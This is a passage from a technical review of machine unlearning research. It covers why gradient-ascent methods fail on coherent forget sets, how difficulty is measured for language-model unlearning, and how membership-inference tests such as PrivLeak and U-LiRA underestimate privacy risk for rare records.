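Both methods damage the network on the larger coherent sets but look harmless on random ones. On the last coherent set, gradient ascent reduced the network to guessing among ten classes. That network still had the best forget-set score of all the gradient ascent settings tried, so even KLoM can give a broken network a good score when it is measured only on the forgotten images. High test accuracy doesn't prove success either, since a method that barely changes the network also keeps its accuracy.

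Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried 35 settings of gradient ascent and 48 of descent-ascent on each set, and plotted the KLoM scores of every run. Most runs either stayed close to the original network or broke it. A few beat doing nothing:

- With 10 random images, some gradient ascent runs came closer to retraining on the forget set without breaking the network. In another comparison on random images, the runs that improved the forget-set score did significant damage elsewhere.
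- With highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- With images from the second component, some descent-ascent runs improved the forget-set score and kept the network intact. They took about 25% of the time needed for retraining, to remove 0.2% of the data.

SCRUB's runs mostly stayed near the original network. Georgiev and colleagues similarly report that earlier methods often did worse than leaving the network unchanged, as measured by KLoM averaged over forgotten, retained and held-out images.

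The dataset also matters, because a method that barely changes the model will score about the same as no unlearning at all. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared original networks with networks retrained without 10% of the data on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates. The 95th-percentile KLoM was only 1.79 on the forgotten images and 1.65 on the retained ones, so almost any method that takes tiny steps would look successful on this dataset.

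### Why descent-ascent can move the wrong way

To explain the failures, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues turn to logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. They can work out exactly where each procedure ends up. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and $R$ for the retain set, descent-ascent minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} e^{-y_i \langle w, x_i\rangle} - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} e^{-y_i \langle w, x_i\rangle} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

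The exponential loss replaces the usual logistic loss, and the last term pulls the weights towards zero. Retraining omits the middle term. Training the original model uses the average loss over all the data.

Suppose the examples fall into separate groups, each with its own feature, and all the examples in a group push that feature's weight upwards. Let $r$ be the group's share of the retain set and $f$ its share of the forget set. Setting the derivative to zero gives the same equation in all three cases:

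$$w e^{w} = \frac{c}{\lambda}.$$

Only $c$ differs among the three models. For the original model, $c$ is the group's share of all the data. For the retrained model it is $r$, and for descent-ascent it is $r - f$. A larger $c$ means a larger weight.

For example, take 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, with $\lambda = 0.1$. One group has 90 of the retained examples and 5 of the forgotten ones, so $r$ is 10% and $f$ is 5%.

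| Procedure | $c$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.095 | 0.549 |
| Retraining | 0.100 | 0.567 |
| Descent-ascent | 0.050 | 0.352 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly, because the group makes up a larger share of the data once the forget set is removed. Descent-ascent lowers the weight from the first step and ends about 12 times as far from the retrained weight as the original was. Stopping early makes this error smaller, but still leaves the weight further from the retrained one than if it had not been updated at all.

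This happens when $f$ lies between $r|S|/(|D|+|S|)$ and $r$, which is between 0.9% and 10% in the example. When $f$ is above $r$, retraining lowers the weight too, so descent-ascent starts in the right direction and then overshoots. If 20 of the 100 forgotten examples came from the group, $c$ would be $-0.1$, so the loss would have no minimum and the weight would fall without limit.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the wrong-way result to strong correlation, with a forget set taken from a single group. But $f$ is then 100%, and their condition holds only if the whole retain set also belongs to that group. All the examples are then interchangeable, so retraining changes nothing, while descent-ascent sends the weight to zero. For a forget set concentrated in one of many groups, the same equations predict overshooting.

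The analysis fits random forget sets well. For these sets, $f$ is close to $r$, so retraining barely changes the weight, but descent-ascent subtracts nearly everything the model has learned about the group.

In a second version, the two groups are correlated. Retained examples have feature values $(1, \epsilon)$ and forgotten ones $(\epsilon, 1)$, so the correlation increases with $\epsilon$. This version has no exact solution, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues derive bounds under which descent-ascent must move away from the retrained model. In their calculations, the range of harmful cases grows with the fraction of data to forget.

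It is unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. In logistic regression, ordinary training on the retain set leads to the retrained model, so any gradient ascent makes the result worse. A neural network that has already fitted the forget set keeps most of its predictions on that set when it trains only on retained data. People use gradient ascent to overcome this problem, which logistic regression doesn't have.

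### Would better tuning or early stopping help?

Early stopping would help in at least one setting. Georgiev and colleagues tested descent-ascent on ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. They used 100 artificial examples with 400 random features each and removed five at random. Descent-ascent first moved the model quickly towards the retrained model and then away from it. Nearly all of the change needed to match the retrained model was in directions that the retained examples did not cover, which may be why gradient ascent worked at first.

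It is hard to know when to stop, because the right loss for each forgotten image is the loss a retrained network would have, which is unknown. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. For their linear model, the size of the gradient on the retain set gives a partial warning, but they see no obvious equivalent for neural networks. There is also no single stopping time that suits every image. When Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images during SCRUB, the outputs for many of them came close to those of retrained networks and then overshot, while the outputs for others were still approaching.

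SCRUB's learning rate was also hard to set. On the 100 images from the first component, suitable values spanned less than a factor of ten, even by a standard that ignored the worst 15% of images. Someone who tries dozens of settings and picks the one with the best KLoM score may find one that works, especially on a small forget set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion of forgetting, because computing KLoM requires the retrained networks that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

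Another option is to weaken the ascent by using a smaller step size on the forget set than on the retain set, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues reply that for any ratio of step sizes, someone can construct a forget set that causes trouble.

The paper's example has 14 labelled points on a line: five negative at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. The task is to forget two of the four points at 4. A small model retrained without them would get 11 of the remaining 12 right, missing only the point at 3. In descent-ascent, the gradients from the two forgotten points cancel those from the two retained points at 4. The model then gets those two retained points wrong and fits the other ten perfectly. This is a local minimum, so further training on the retain set may not repair it. Halving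 the step size on the forget set would fix this case, but not all others.

More recent work also suggests that tuning matters but has limits. *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, 2026) shows that changing the order of the forgotten examples alters the balance between forgetting and retention, with the same computing budget. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly, an update that improves one objective must worsen the other. It may be better to intervene during the original training. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) finds that networks trained until a late jump in their accuracy on new data have less correlated forget and retain gradients, which makes selective forgetting easier.

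### Methods that the argument does not cover

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exempt methods that don't try to worsen performance on the forget set, such as influence-function methods and certified methods, which have a proven bound on $\varepsilon$. The random-set lemma applies to relabelling methods because they too can push accuracy on the forget set below the retrained network's.

Methods that avoid gradient ascent can also be unreliable. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership attacks to find a lower bound on each method's $\varepsilon$, with $\delta$ set to zero. The bounds were very small for certified methods but often in the tens or higher for the others. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 allows one outcome to be about 22,000 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Gradient ascent and descent-ascent had large bounds, but so did fine-tuning on the retain set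 and methods based on second derivatives, neither of which needs ascent.

Georgiev and colleagues' own method is meant to supply the missing targets. It starts with the original network's output for an image and subtracts the estimated effect of every forgotten image. It then trains the network to match these predicted outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Test accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 90.0% on all nine sets, and the KLoM scores approached those of full retraining. The unlearning step takes little computation, not counting the 20,000 networks trained to produce the estimates. A substitute that needed a thousandth of the computation scored worse, but still better than the earlier methods.

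They also tried a simpler version that used only memorization scores and ignored the images' effects on one another. It predicted the retrained networks' outputs as well as the full method did when the forget set was random, but did clearly worse when the set was coherent, particularly on the hardest images.

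## Common and unusual texts in language model unlearning

Georgiev and colleagues could compare unlearning with retraining image by image because small image classifiers are cheap to train. Few people can afford to train a large language model twice, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside auditors usually can't get the training data either. Most researchers therefore settle for a simpler goal, which is that the model should stop reproducing the forget set and keep everything else it learned.

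This goal is closer to an absolute score than to a measure of the difference from a retrained model. It can therefore make ordinary texts look hard to forget, as ordinary images looked in the search by Fan and colleagues.

### Random strings and ordinary sentences

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, had a reference model for comparison because they used a translation model small enough to train more than once. They trained T5-base, which has 220 million weights, on about 4.6 million pairs of English and German sentences. The reference model trained only on these pairs, while the model used for unlearning also trained on six forget sets of 512 texts each.

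Three of the sets held ordinary sentence pairs from the same collection, which Baluta and colleagues call in-distribution. The other three held "canaries", random strings of ten letters and digits, which they call out-of-distribution. For each kind of text, one set appeared once in the training data, one ten times and one 100 times. Baluta and colleagues then ran plain gradient ascent on one set at a time. With 32 texts per step, a full pass took 16 steps.

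To measure success, they compare how surprising a text is with how surprising similar unseen texts are. Let $L(\theta, x)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on text $x$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole text. For $n$ comparison texts $r_j$ that no model trained on,

$$g(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(\theta,x)}{L(\theta,x)+L(\theta,r_j)}.$$

This is one half when $x$ is as surprising as the comparison texts, and close to zero when the model knows $x$ almost by heart. The *generalized exposure* of $x$ compares the reference model $\theta_r$ with the unlearned model $\theta_u$:

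$$\text{GenEx}(x) = \log_2 \mathbb{E}[g(x;\theta_r)] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}[g(x;\theta_u)].$$

Suppose a canary has a loss of 10 after unlearning, while unseen random strings have a loss of 30. Then $g$ is 10/40, or 0.25. The reference model saw neither the canary nor the random strings, so its $g$ is 0.5, and the exposure is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$. An exposure of zero matches the reference model, and a negative exposure means over-forgetting. With natural logarithms, the absolute value of the exposure is a lower bound on the $\varepsilon$ in the formal definition of unlearning (with $\delta$ at zero). A large value therefore proves that unlearning has failed, but a small value doesn't prove that it has succeeded.

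After one pass of gradient ascent, the average exposure of the ordinary sentences had dropped to its minimum, while that of the canaries was still above 1, so the canaries needed more steps. But forgetting the canaries barely changed translation quality, whereas forgetting ordinary sentences quickly made it worse. Baluta and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations, and their models started at about 26. The reference model had not been trained on the forgotten sentences and its score was no worse for it, so the drop came entirely from gradient ascent.

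The claim about extra steps is less certain than the claim about damage. Generalized exposure extends an older measure, exposure, which ranks a canary among unseen strings. On the older measure, a canary in the middle of the ranking scores 1, not 0. Baluta and colleagues say their canary scores can't exceed the logarithm of the number of comparison strings, which is true of the older measure but not of generalized exposure. If their canary curves use the older measure, a score just above 1 would mean the model had forgotten the canaries almost completely.

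Unlearning ordinary sentences harms a model more than unlearning random strings because it also affects similar sentences in the training data. When Baluta and colleagues unlearned one set, the exposure of the most similar sentences in another set, which they weren't trying to forget, also fell. The exposure of similar sentences from outside the training data changed by 0.1 at most, probably because the model had memorized little about them. Random strings don't resemble any of the translations, so gradient ascent can unlearn them without much effect on anything else.

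When Baluta and colleagues stopped unlearning earlier, as soon as the average exposure fell below a threshold, the losses on ordinary sentences were more like the reference model's. For models too large to train twice, they propose *relative exposure*, which replaces the reference model's result for $x$ with the original model's result for similar texts that were not in its training data. Relative exposure tracked generalized exposure well for ordinary sentences.

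They also sorted the ordinary sentences by difficulty, defined as the reference model's loss. Harder sentences had slightly better trade-offs between forgetting and translation quality, because gradient ascent over-forgot them less. This conflicts with the opening of their experiments section, where they describe difficult examples as more damaging to unlearn, but it is consistent with their result for canaries.

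### How one outlier can make unlearning slower than retraining

Theory also suggests that unusual data mainly make unlearning slower. In *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) ask how many examples one can delete within a fixed limit on error or computing time. Their main results cover models much simpler than neural networks, such as regularized linear regression, where the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction.

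Their basic method doesn't use gradient ascent. It starts from the original model, runs gradient descent on the retain set, and then adds random noise to hide any remaining difference from a retrained model. A model with $n$ training examples can lose on the order of

$$n\sqrt{\alpha}$$

of them before its error exceeds the best possible error by $\alpha$. This holds for any forget set within a training set drawn from the same source as the test data, even if an adversary picks it, and an earlier lower bound shows that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The alternative of training with differential privacy and then ignoring deletion requests allows only about $n\sqrt{\alpha\varepsilon/d}$ deletions, where $d$ is the number of weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a million weights, the first formula allows a tenth of the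 data and the second one example in 10,000.

The time bounds show where the trouble with outliers comes from. Let $m$ be the number of forgotten examples and $D$ the distance between the random starting weights and the best ones. If no single example can have a gradient larger than $G$, the two times are of order

$$\text{training: } nd\log\!\Big(\frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}D^2\Big), \qquad \text{unlearning: } nd\log\!\Big(1+\frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{Gm}{n}\Big)^2\Big).$$

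Both formulas depend on the distance between gradient descent's starting point and the minimum. Deleting a few ordinary examples hardly moves the minimum, so unlearning starts close to the new one. With squared error, however, the gradient has no upper limit $G$, because an example's gradient grows with the distance between its target value and the prediction.

The simplest case is a one-number model that learns the average of its data. Suppose 999 examples average 0 and the last one is 1,000,000. The original model is 1,000, and the model retrained without the outlier is 0. If each step halves the remaining distance, getting within 0.01 of the retrained model takes 17 steps from the original model but only 9 from an arbitrary starting value of 5. Moving the outlier further away can make this gap arbitrarily large. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for a suitable loss, a single example can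 have this effect whatever the retained data are.

Their remedy is to change the original training. At each step, and for each weight, the robust version drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest gradients before averaging the rest. Unlearning then takes time of order

$$nd\log\!\Big(1+\frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}\,\frac{m}{n}\,E\Big),$$

where $E$ is the average squared gradient of the retained examples at their own best fit. The forgotten data appear only through their number, so an attacker can no longer slow unlearning down by planting extreme examples.

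Allouah and colleagues tested a linear regression with 1,000 examples, adding 1,000 to the labels of the examples they planned to forget. The basic method took up to ten times as many unlearning steps as the robust one, and tests on California house prices gave a similar result. They tested forget sets of up to 45% of the data, although their proof covers at most a third. The robust method requires someone to choose how much to trim before knowing what people will ask to delete. In a neural network, the method might also suppress rare examples that are correct and useful, the kind that Feldman argues a good model has to memorize.

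In both studies, unusual data take longer to remove, and removing them doesn't necessarily hurt the rest of the model, but the mechanisms differ. An extreme label shifts a linear model far from the correct fit, while a random string barely affects how a model translates German.

### Memory Removal Difficulty

In *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) find the opposite: rare texts take fewer updates to unlearn than common ones. They first test how much a random choice of texts affects a comparison between two methods, GradDiff and NPO. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model, which is meant to prevent the collapse that gradient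 ascent often causes.

They repeated the test five times with randomly chosen texts, both individually and in groups. Each time, they ran unlearning until the model's memorization of the texts fell below a threshold, then measured its performance on other tasks. NPO usually preserved more of that performance, but GradDiff did better on some samples. A benchmark that used those samples would have ranked GradDiff above NPO. Five repeats are enough to show that the ranking can reverse, but too few to estimate how often it does.

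Feng and colleagues wanted to predict which texts would cause trouble. By analogy with human long-term memories, which tend to survive mild brain injuries, they assume that a model's most stable predictions are the hardest to remove. Let $P_t(\theta)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. *Memory Removal Difficulty*, or MRD, adds a small random perturbation $\xi$ to the weights and measures the relative change:

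$$\text{MRD}(x) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\sum_{t}\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\xi)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|.$$

If a text has two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2, and the perturbation changes them to −0.6 and −2.2 on average, the relative changes are −0.2 and −0.1, and the MRD is 0.3. Despite the name, a larger value means the text is easier to forget.

Feng and colleagues computed MRD for texts from TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The table shows the scores they report.

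| Property of the text | MRD when the property is low | MRD when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.637 | 0.253 |
| Complexity | 0.309 | 1.003 |
| Rare words | 0.393 | 0.719 |
| Initial probability | 0.348 | 0.769 |

The first three rows fit their explanation. A plain sentence about where someone was born follows a pattern that appears many times in the training data, and many other texts support the same prediction, so small changes to the weights have little effect on it. Gradient ascent works by making small changes to the weights, so it needs more of them to unlearn such a sentence. Predicting an unusual sentence depends on more specific weight settings, which a small change can disrupt.

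Feng and colleagues write that texts with a high initial probability have low MRD and are hard to forget, but in the last row of their table, high-probability texts score more than twice as high as low-probability ones. The formula gives a reason to believe the table. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is close to zero, and dividing by it inflates the relative change. If a token's probability drops from 99% to 98%, its log-probability changes by about 101%, while a drop from 10% to 9% changes it by less than 5%. Their argument treats $P_t$ as a positive number that grows with probability. The claim that frequent texts are hard to forget is therefore much better supported than the claim about probable texts.

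Length may explain some of the other differences. Feng and colleagues say that they normalize for length, but their formula sums over the tokens without dividing by their number. The example answers in the high-scoring groups are also much longer: 46 words against 5 for complexity, 18 against 7 for frequency and 20 against 7 for rare words. Length can't be the full explanation, because the examples for initial probability show the opposite pattern.

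### A contradiction about curvature

Feng and colleagues also derive an approximation for small perturbations. A random perturbation is as likely to push each weight up as down, so the first-order effects cancel on average and only curvature remains:

$$\text{MRD}(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left|\sum_t \frac{\text{Tr}(H_t)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the perturbation, and $\text{Tr}(H_t)$ adds up the curvature of $P_t$ along every weight. More curvature generally gives a larger MRD, which by definition means easier forgetting. Feng and colleagues interpret the formula backwards, writing that high curvature makes a model less sensitive to changes in its weights, so that forgetting takes more updates. This interpretation also conflicts with their description of simple sentences as having low curvature and being hard to forget.

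The mistake may matter less than it seems because the published algorithm, unlike the definition, takes the absolute value for each perturbation before averaging. If one perturbation changes the sum by 0.3 and another by −0.3, the definition gives zero, but the algorithm gives 0.3. The first-order effects no longer cancel, and they should dominate for small perturbations. So MRD probably measures how steeply the text's probability changes with the weights, rather than how much it curves. That would make it a more natural predictor for gradient ascent, which follows the slope.

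In a small test, MRD predicted how many updates it took to unlearn a text. Feng and colleagues picked ten random texts from TOFU and ten from WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous knowledge, and unlearned each text separately with several methods. Texts with a lower MRD needed more updates, and the ranking of texts by updates needed was mostly the same across methods.

### Hard to push below a threshold

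Feng and colleagues call a text hard if the model needs many updates before the text counts as forgotten. They stop updating when two measures of memorization fall below their averages for all texts under the original model: the share of tokens that the model's top guess gets right, and how much of the text the model reproduces from its opening words. The thresholds are the same for every text, regardless of how a retrained model would perform on it.

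This can reverse the order. In a hypothetical example, the original model predicts 90% of the tokens correctly in both a common text and a rare one, and the threshold is 60%. A retrained model would predict 75% of the tokens correctly in the common text, because that text resembles many others, and 30% in the rare one.

| Text | Gap to retraining if nothing is done | Gap at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
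| Common | 15 points too high | 15 points too low |
| Rare | 60 points too high | 30 points too high |

The common text counts as hard because it takes more updates to reach 60%, but those updates leave the model exactly as far from a retrained model as it was at the start. The rare text counts as easy because unlearning stops after a few updates, when the model still retains far too much of it. The rare text is harder by the measure Zhao and colleagues use for images, which is the gap from a retrained model.

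The lack of a retrained model can't explain every disagreement, since some researchers also count updates and expect a different order. Tang and Khanna suggest that atypical images need more unlearning steps because a network usually takes more updates to learn them. Baluta and colleagues' canaries also took more steps than ordinary sentences, if we are reading their scores correctly. Different stopping points may explain part of this. A canary has to become about as surprising as unpredictable strings, while a rare sentence about an invented author only has to fall below the average for the forget set's benchmark.

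*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) derives a lower bound under which unlearning becomes harder as success is judged by a stricter comparison with retraining, and as the retrained model becomes more sensitive to the retained data.

### Repeated facts and common patterns

A text can be "frequent" because it follows a common pattern or because the same fact appears many times. Deleting one sentence that follows a common pattern leaves the pattern in the data used for retraining, but deleting every copy of a fact removes the fact.

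Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested how repeating facts in the training data affects unlearning. They trained small GPT-2 language models on 10,000 generated fictional biographies, in which one group of people's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. The researchers then used gradient ascent to unlearn the answers to questions such as where a person worked, and checked whether the model could still complete that person's biography.

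In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups, but the model could still complete about 20 percentage points more of the repeated biographies than of the others. The larger models gave fewer correct answers after unlearning but retained more of the biographies, so a test based only on questions would have overestimated how much they had forgotten.

The pattern was similar for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together in that data, and compared facts whose typical counts differed by a factor of at least 100. For the same loss of other abilities, the model forgot rare facts faster. Even when it stopped answering questions about frequent facts, its score on a true-or-false test of those facts stayed at 99% or more of the original.

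They had no retrained model either, but in the biography experiment it is fairly clear how one would behave. A model that had never seen any of a fictional person's biographies couldn't know that person's employer, whether the original data contained one copy or ten. Repeated facts are therefore hard to forget by either standard. This result is stronger than the one for common sentence patterns, where much of the apparent difficulty may come from knowledge the model is supposed to keep.

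The effect of frequency also depends on the unlearning method. When Krishnan and colleagues instead trained the GPT-2 models to answer "I don't know", the models learned the reply but could still complete at least 98% of the biographies in both groups, so the method had removed almost none of the information.

### Choosing the order of the texts

Feng and colleagues improve existing methods by using MRD to unlearn easier texts more often at first. The table gives their results on TOFU, in per cent, with the same number of updates for each pair. "Forgetting" averages three measures on the forget set, and "other performance" averages accuracy and word overlap on retained authors, real authors and world facts. PO trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten authors.

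| Method | Forgetting, original → with MRD | Other performance, original → with MRD |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46.45 → 47.33 | 54.49 → 61.35 |
| GradDiff | 94.67 → 94.69 | 72.74 → 73.34 |
| PO | 76.86 → 79.53 | 64.35 → 65.01 |
| NPO | 93.59 → 94.57 | 77.29 → 80.05 |

The average gains are about 1.1 points for forgetting and 2.7 points for other performance. Nearly two thirds of the gain in other performance comes from plain gradient ascent, the weakest method, and GradDiff barely changes. The forgetting score is absolute, so over-forgetting also improves it.

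These gains are far smaller than the theory behind the method predicts. Feng and colleagues calculate that weighted sampling makes gradient ascent more efficient by a factor equal to the number of forgotten texts, here 400. The calculation can't be right, because if every text had the same MRD, weighted sampling would be identical to random sampling, but the formula would still give a 400-fold improvement. The paper also contains two opposite sampling rules: one makes the probability of choosing a text proportional to MRD, which favours easy texts as intended, and the other makes it proportional to 1/MRD, which favours hard ones.

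Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, propose a different way to predict difficulty. They look for each text's *circuit*, the connections inside the model that matter most for its prediction. They then compare it with the circuits of two reference groups, found with a search like the one Fan and colleagues used for images. If $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the circuit's similarities to the easy and hard groups, the difficulty score is

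$$\text{CUD}(x) = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

A text is "hard" here if the model still has a low loss on it after unlearning, which is another absolute definition. A text with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy group and 0.4 to the hard group scores 0.25, which makes it fairly easy. The circuits for easy texts relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, and those for hard texts relied more on connections close to the output. Cheng and colleagues equate hard texts with highly memorized ones, but the same kind of search on images found ordinary, redundant pictures.

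They replaced TOFU's usual forget set with texts chosen by this score. Averaged over four methods, unlearning efficacy fell by 14.1 points on the hard set and rose by 3.3 on the easy one. The methods ranked in the same order, but NPO's lead over GradDiff shrank from 10.6 points on the usual set to 2.5 on the hard set. A slightly different selection might have reversed their order, as some of Feng and colleagues' random samples did.

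Across all the TOFU texts, however, the circuit score had a correlation of −0.27 with difficulty as measured by MRD. Texts that are hard by one measure tend, if anything, to be easier by the other, whereas two good measures of the same difficulty should have a clearly positive correlation. Benchmarks built with the two scores would therefore test methods on quite different texts.

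## Privacy tests on rare people and planted records

Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that standard tests underestimate the risk to people with unusual data, because random forget sets contain few of them. For example, a model trained on a company's emails learns little from one more message with a Houston phone number, but it may memorize the only message with an Allentown one. If both senders ask for deletion, a test on a random forget set mostly reflects the risk to people like the Houston sender. They measure risk by how differently a membership attack performs on the unlearned and retrained models, so over-forgetting also counts as leakage.

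### Rare area codes in the Enron emails

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-2 7B on emails from the energy company Enron and on case records from the European Court of Human Rights. They looked at phone area codes, email domains and years of judgment. In the Enron emails, Houston's area code (713) appears 135,307 times and Allentown's (484) appears once. For each kind of detail, they compared three forget sets:

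- The random set has 100 records drawn from those that contain the detail.
- The planted set has the same 100 records, but with the detail changed to its rarest value, such as area code 484.
- The minority set has 100 real records with the rarest values. "Minority" here means any group that shares a rare value, whether or not it is a demographic minority.

The random and planted sets share one retrained model and differ only in the chosen detail, so any extra leakage must come from the rare value. However, the model trains on 100 planted emails that all have the same area code, so the test is closer to a small group requesting deletion together than to one person with a unique number.

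The study used three attacks and seven unlearning methods (the text says six, but the tables list seven). The attacks look at the model's loss on a text, at that loss divided by the text's compressed size, or at the least likely fifth of its tokens. The last attack is called Min-K%. For each attack, the leakage is

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{AUC_u - AUC_r}{AUC_r},$$

where $AUC_u$ and $AUC_r$ are the attack's scores on the unlearned and retrained models. The AUC is the chance that the attack rates a random forgotten record as more likely to be training data than a random test record.

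Wei and colleagues report at least 20% more leakage for the planted and minority sets than for the random set in most cases. For phone numbers, this holds in their tables for 38 of 42 comparisons with GPT-2 and 30 of 42 with Llama-2. In the other 12 Llama-2 comparisons, leakage was lower than on the random set. Eleven of these involve gradient ascent, NegGrad+ or random relabelling, which often over-forgot. Gradient ascent also destroyed the Llama-2 model's ability to predict text, so its scores on that model are weak evidence about rare people.

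### How much of the extra leakage is real?

The Min-K% results for GPT-2 and phone numbers show where the extra leakage comes from.

| Forget set | AUC, original model | AUC, after SCRUB | AUC, retrained model | PrivLeak after SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Planted | 0.592 | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.450 |
| Minority | 0.471 | 0.472 | 0.309 | 0.527 |

The attack scores the planted emails no higher than the random ones on the original model. But the retrained model assigns lower probability to emails with a rare area code, so training on the planted emails made a larger difference, as one would expect if the model memorized them more.

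PrivLeak makes this effect look bigger because it divides the difference in AUC by the retrained model's AUC, which is lower for rare data. Before unlearning, PrivLeak is 75% higher on the minority set than on the random set, but the difference in AUC is only 18% higher (0.162 against 0.137).

SCRUB left all three sets about as exposed as they were before unlearning, partly because its forgetting term had a weight of only 0.01. NegGrad+'s was even lower, at 0.001. For these methods, the test mostly measures what the model had memorized before unlearning.

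Wei and colleagues found the best balance of privacy and performance with Langevin Unlearning, which adds noise during both the original training and the unlearning. On the minority set, its PrivLeak was 0.264, half of SCRUB's. But the model trained with noise already had a PrivLeak of about 0.268 before unlearning, so nearly all of the benefit came from the noisy training.

For email domains, the choice of forget set changed how well gradient ascent appeared to work. With the loss attack on GPT-2, the AUC after gradient ascent was similar on all three sets, at 0.307 on the random set, 0.297 on the planted set and 0.287 on the minority set. The retrained model's AUCs were 0.426, 0.359 and 0.165, in the same order. Gradient ascent therefore over-forgot the random records but left the minority records exposed, which a benchmark with only the random set would have missed.

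All of these results come from a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Attacks tailored to one record

The retrained model's AUC of 0.309 on rare phone numbers suggests a weakness in the attack. The attack compares rare emails with ordinary test emails, so it tends to classify the rare ones as unseen even when the model trained on them. A *per-example attack* avoids this by comparing, for each record, the outputs of models that trained on it with those of models that didn't.

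Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted an existing per-example attack, LiRA, to unlearning and called the result U-LiRA. The attacker trains many models on data like the target's. Some of them train on the record and then unlearn it, and others never see it. For each model, the attacker turns its confidence $p$ in the correct answer into a score, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. If the target model's score is $o$, the estimated probability that it trained on the record and then unlearned it is

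$$\frac{N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+N(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}.$$

Here $N$ is the height of a bell curve, $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation for the models that unlearned the record, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are those for the models that never saw it.

Suppose an image of a plain pigeon scores about 5 whether or not a model trained on it, while an image of a camouflaged nightjar scores about 1 after unlearning and −2 if the model never trained on it. An attack that labels everything above 3 as training data gives each image the same label in both cases, so its labels don't reveal whether the model trained on either one. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, the per-example attack assigns a 99% probability that the model had trained on a nightjar image that scores 1. For the pigeon, the attack does no better than chance.

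Hayes and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 256 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. They unlearned 40 sets of 200 images from each network, always from the same class. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and an ordinary attack were both more than 78% accurate. After unlearning with SCRUB or $\ell_1$-sparse, the ordinary attack's accuracy fell below 55%, where 50% is guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the ordinary attack's. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the ordinary attack was more misleading about how much privacy remained than about which method was better.

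The averages also hid opposite effects on different images. Every method made some forgotten images easier to detect than before unlearning. Many retained images also became easier to detect, with more than half affected by SCRUB or $\ell_1$-sparse and nearly 70% by NegGrad+. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that U-LiRA models only forgotten and unseen records, and proposes an attack that also identifies retained ones.

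Hayes and colleagues planted 100 random strings, 100 private facts and 100 false answers in the fine-tuning data of Google's PaLM 2 language model. The U-LiRA attack's accuracy stayed at around 80% or higher on the facts and false answers. On the random strings, it fell sharply after two passes of unlearning and then rose to 100%, because the model had over-forgotten them and assigned them lower probability than strings it had never seen.

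The researchers then tried stopping the unlearning of each string once the model gave it as low a probability as an unseen string. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time. Unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of the ones they had already stopped unlearning, probably because the model was learning to give all random strings a low probability.

### The other records in the forget set

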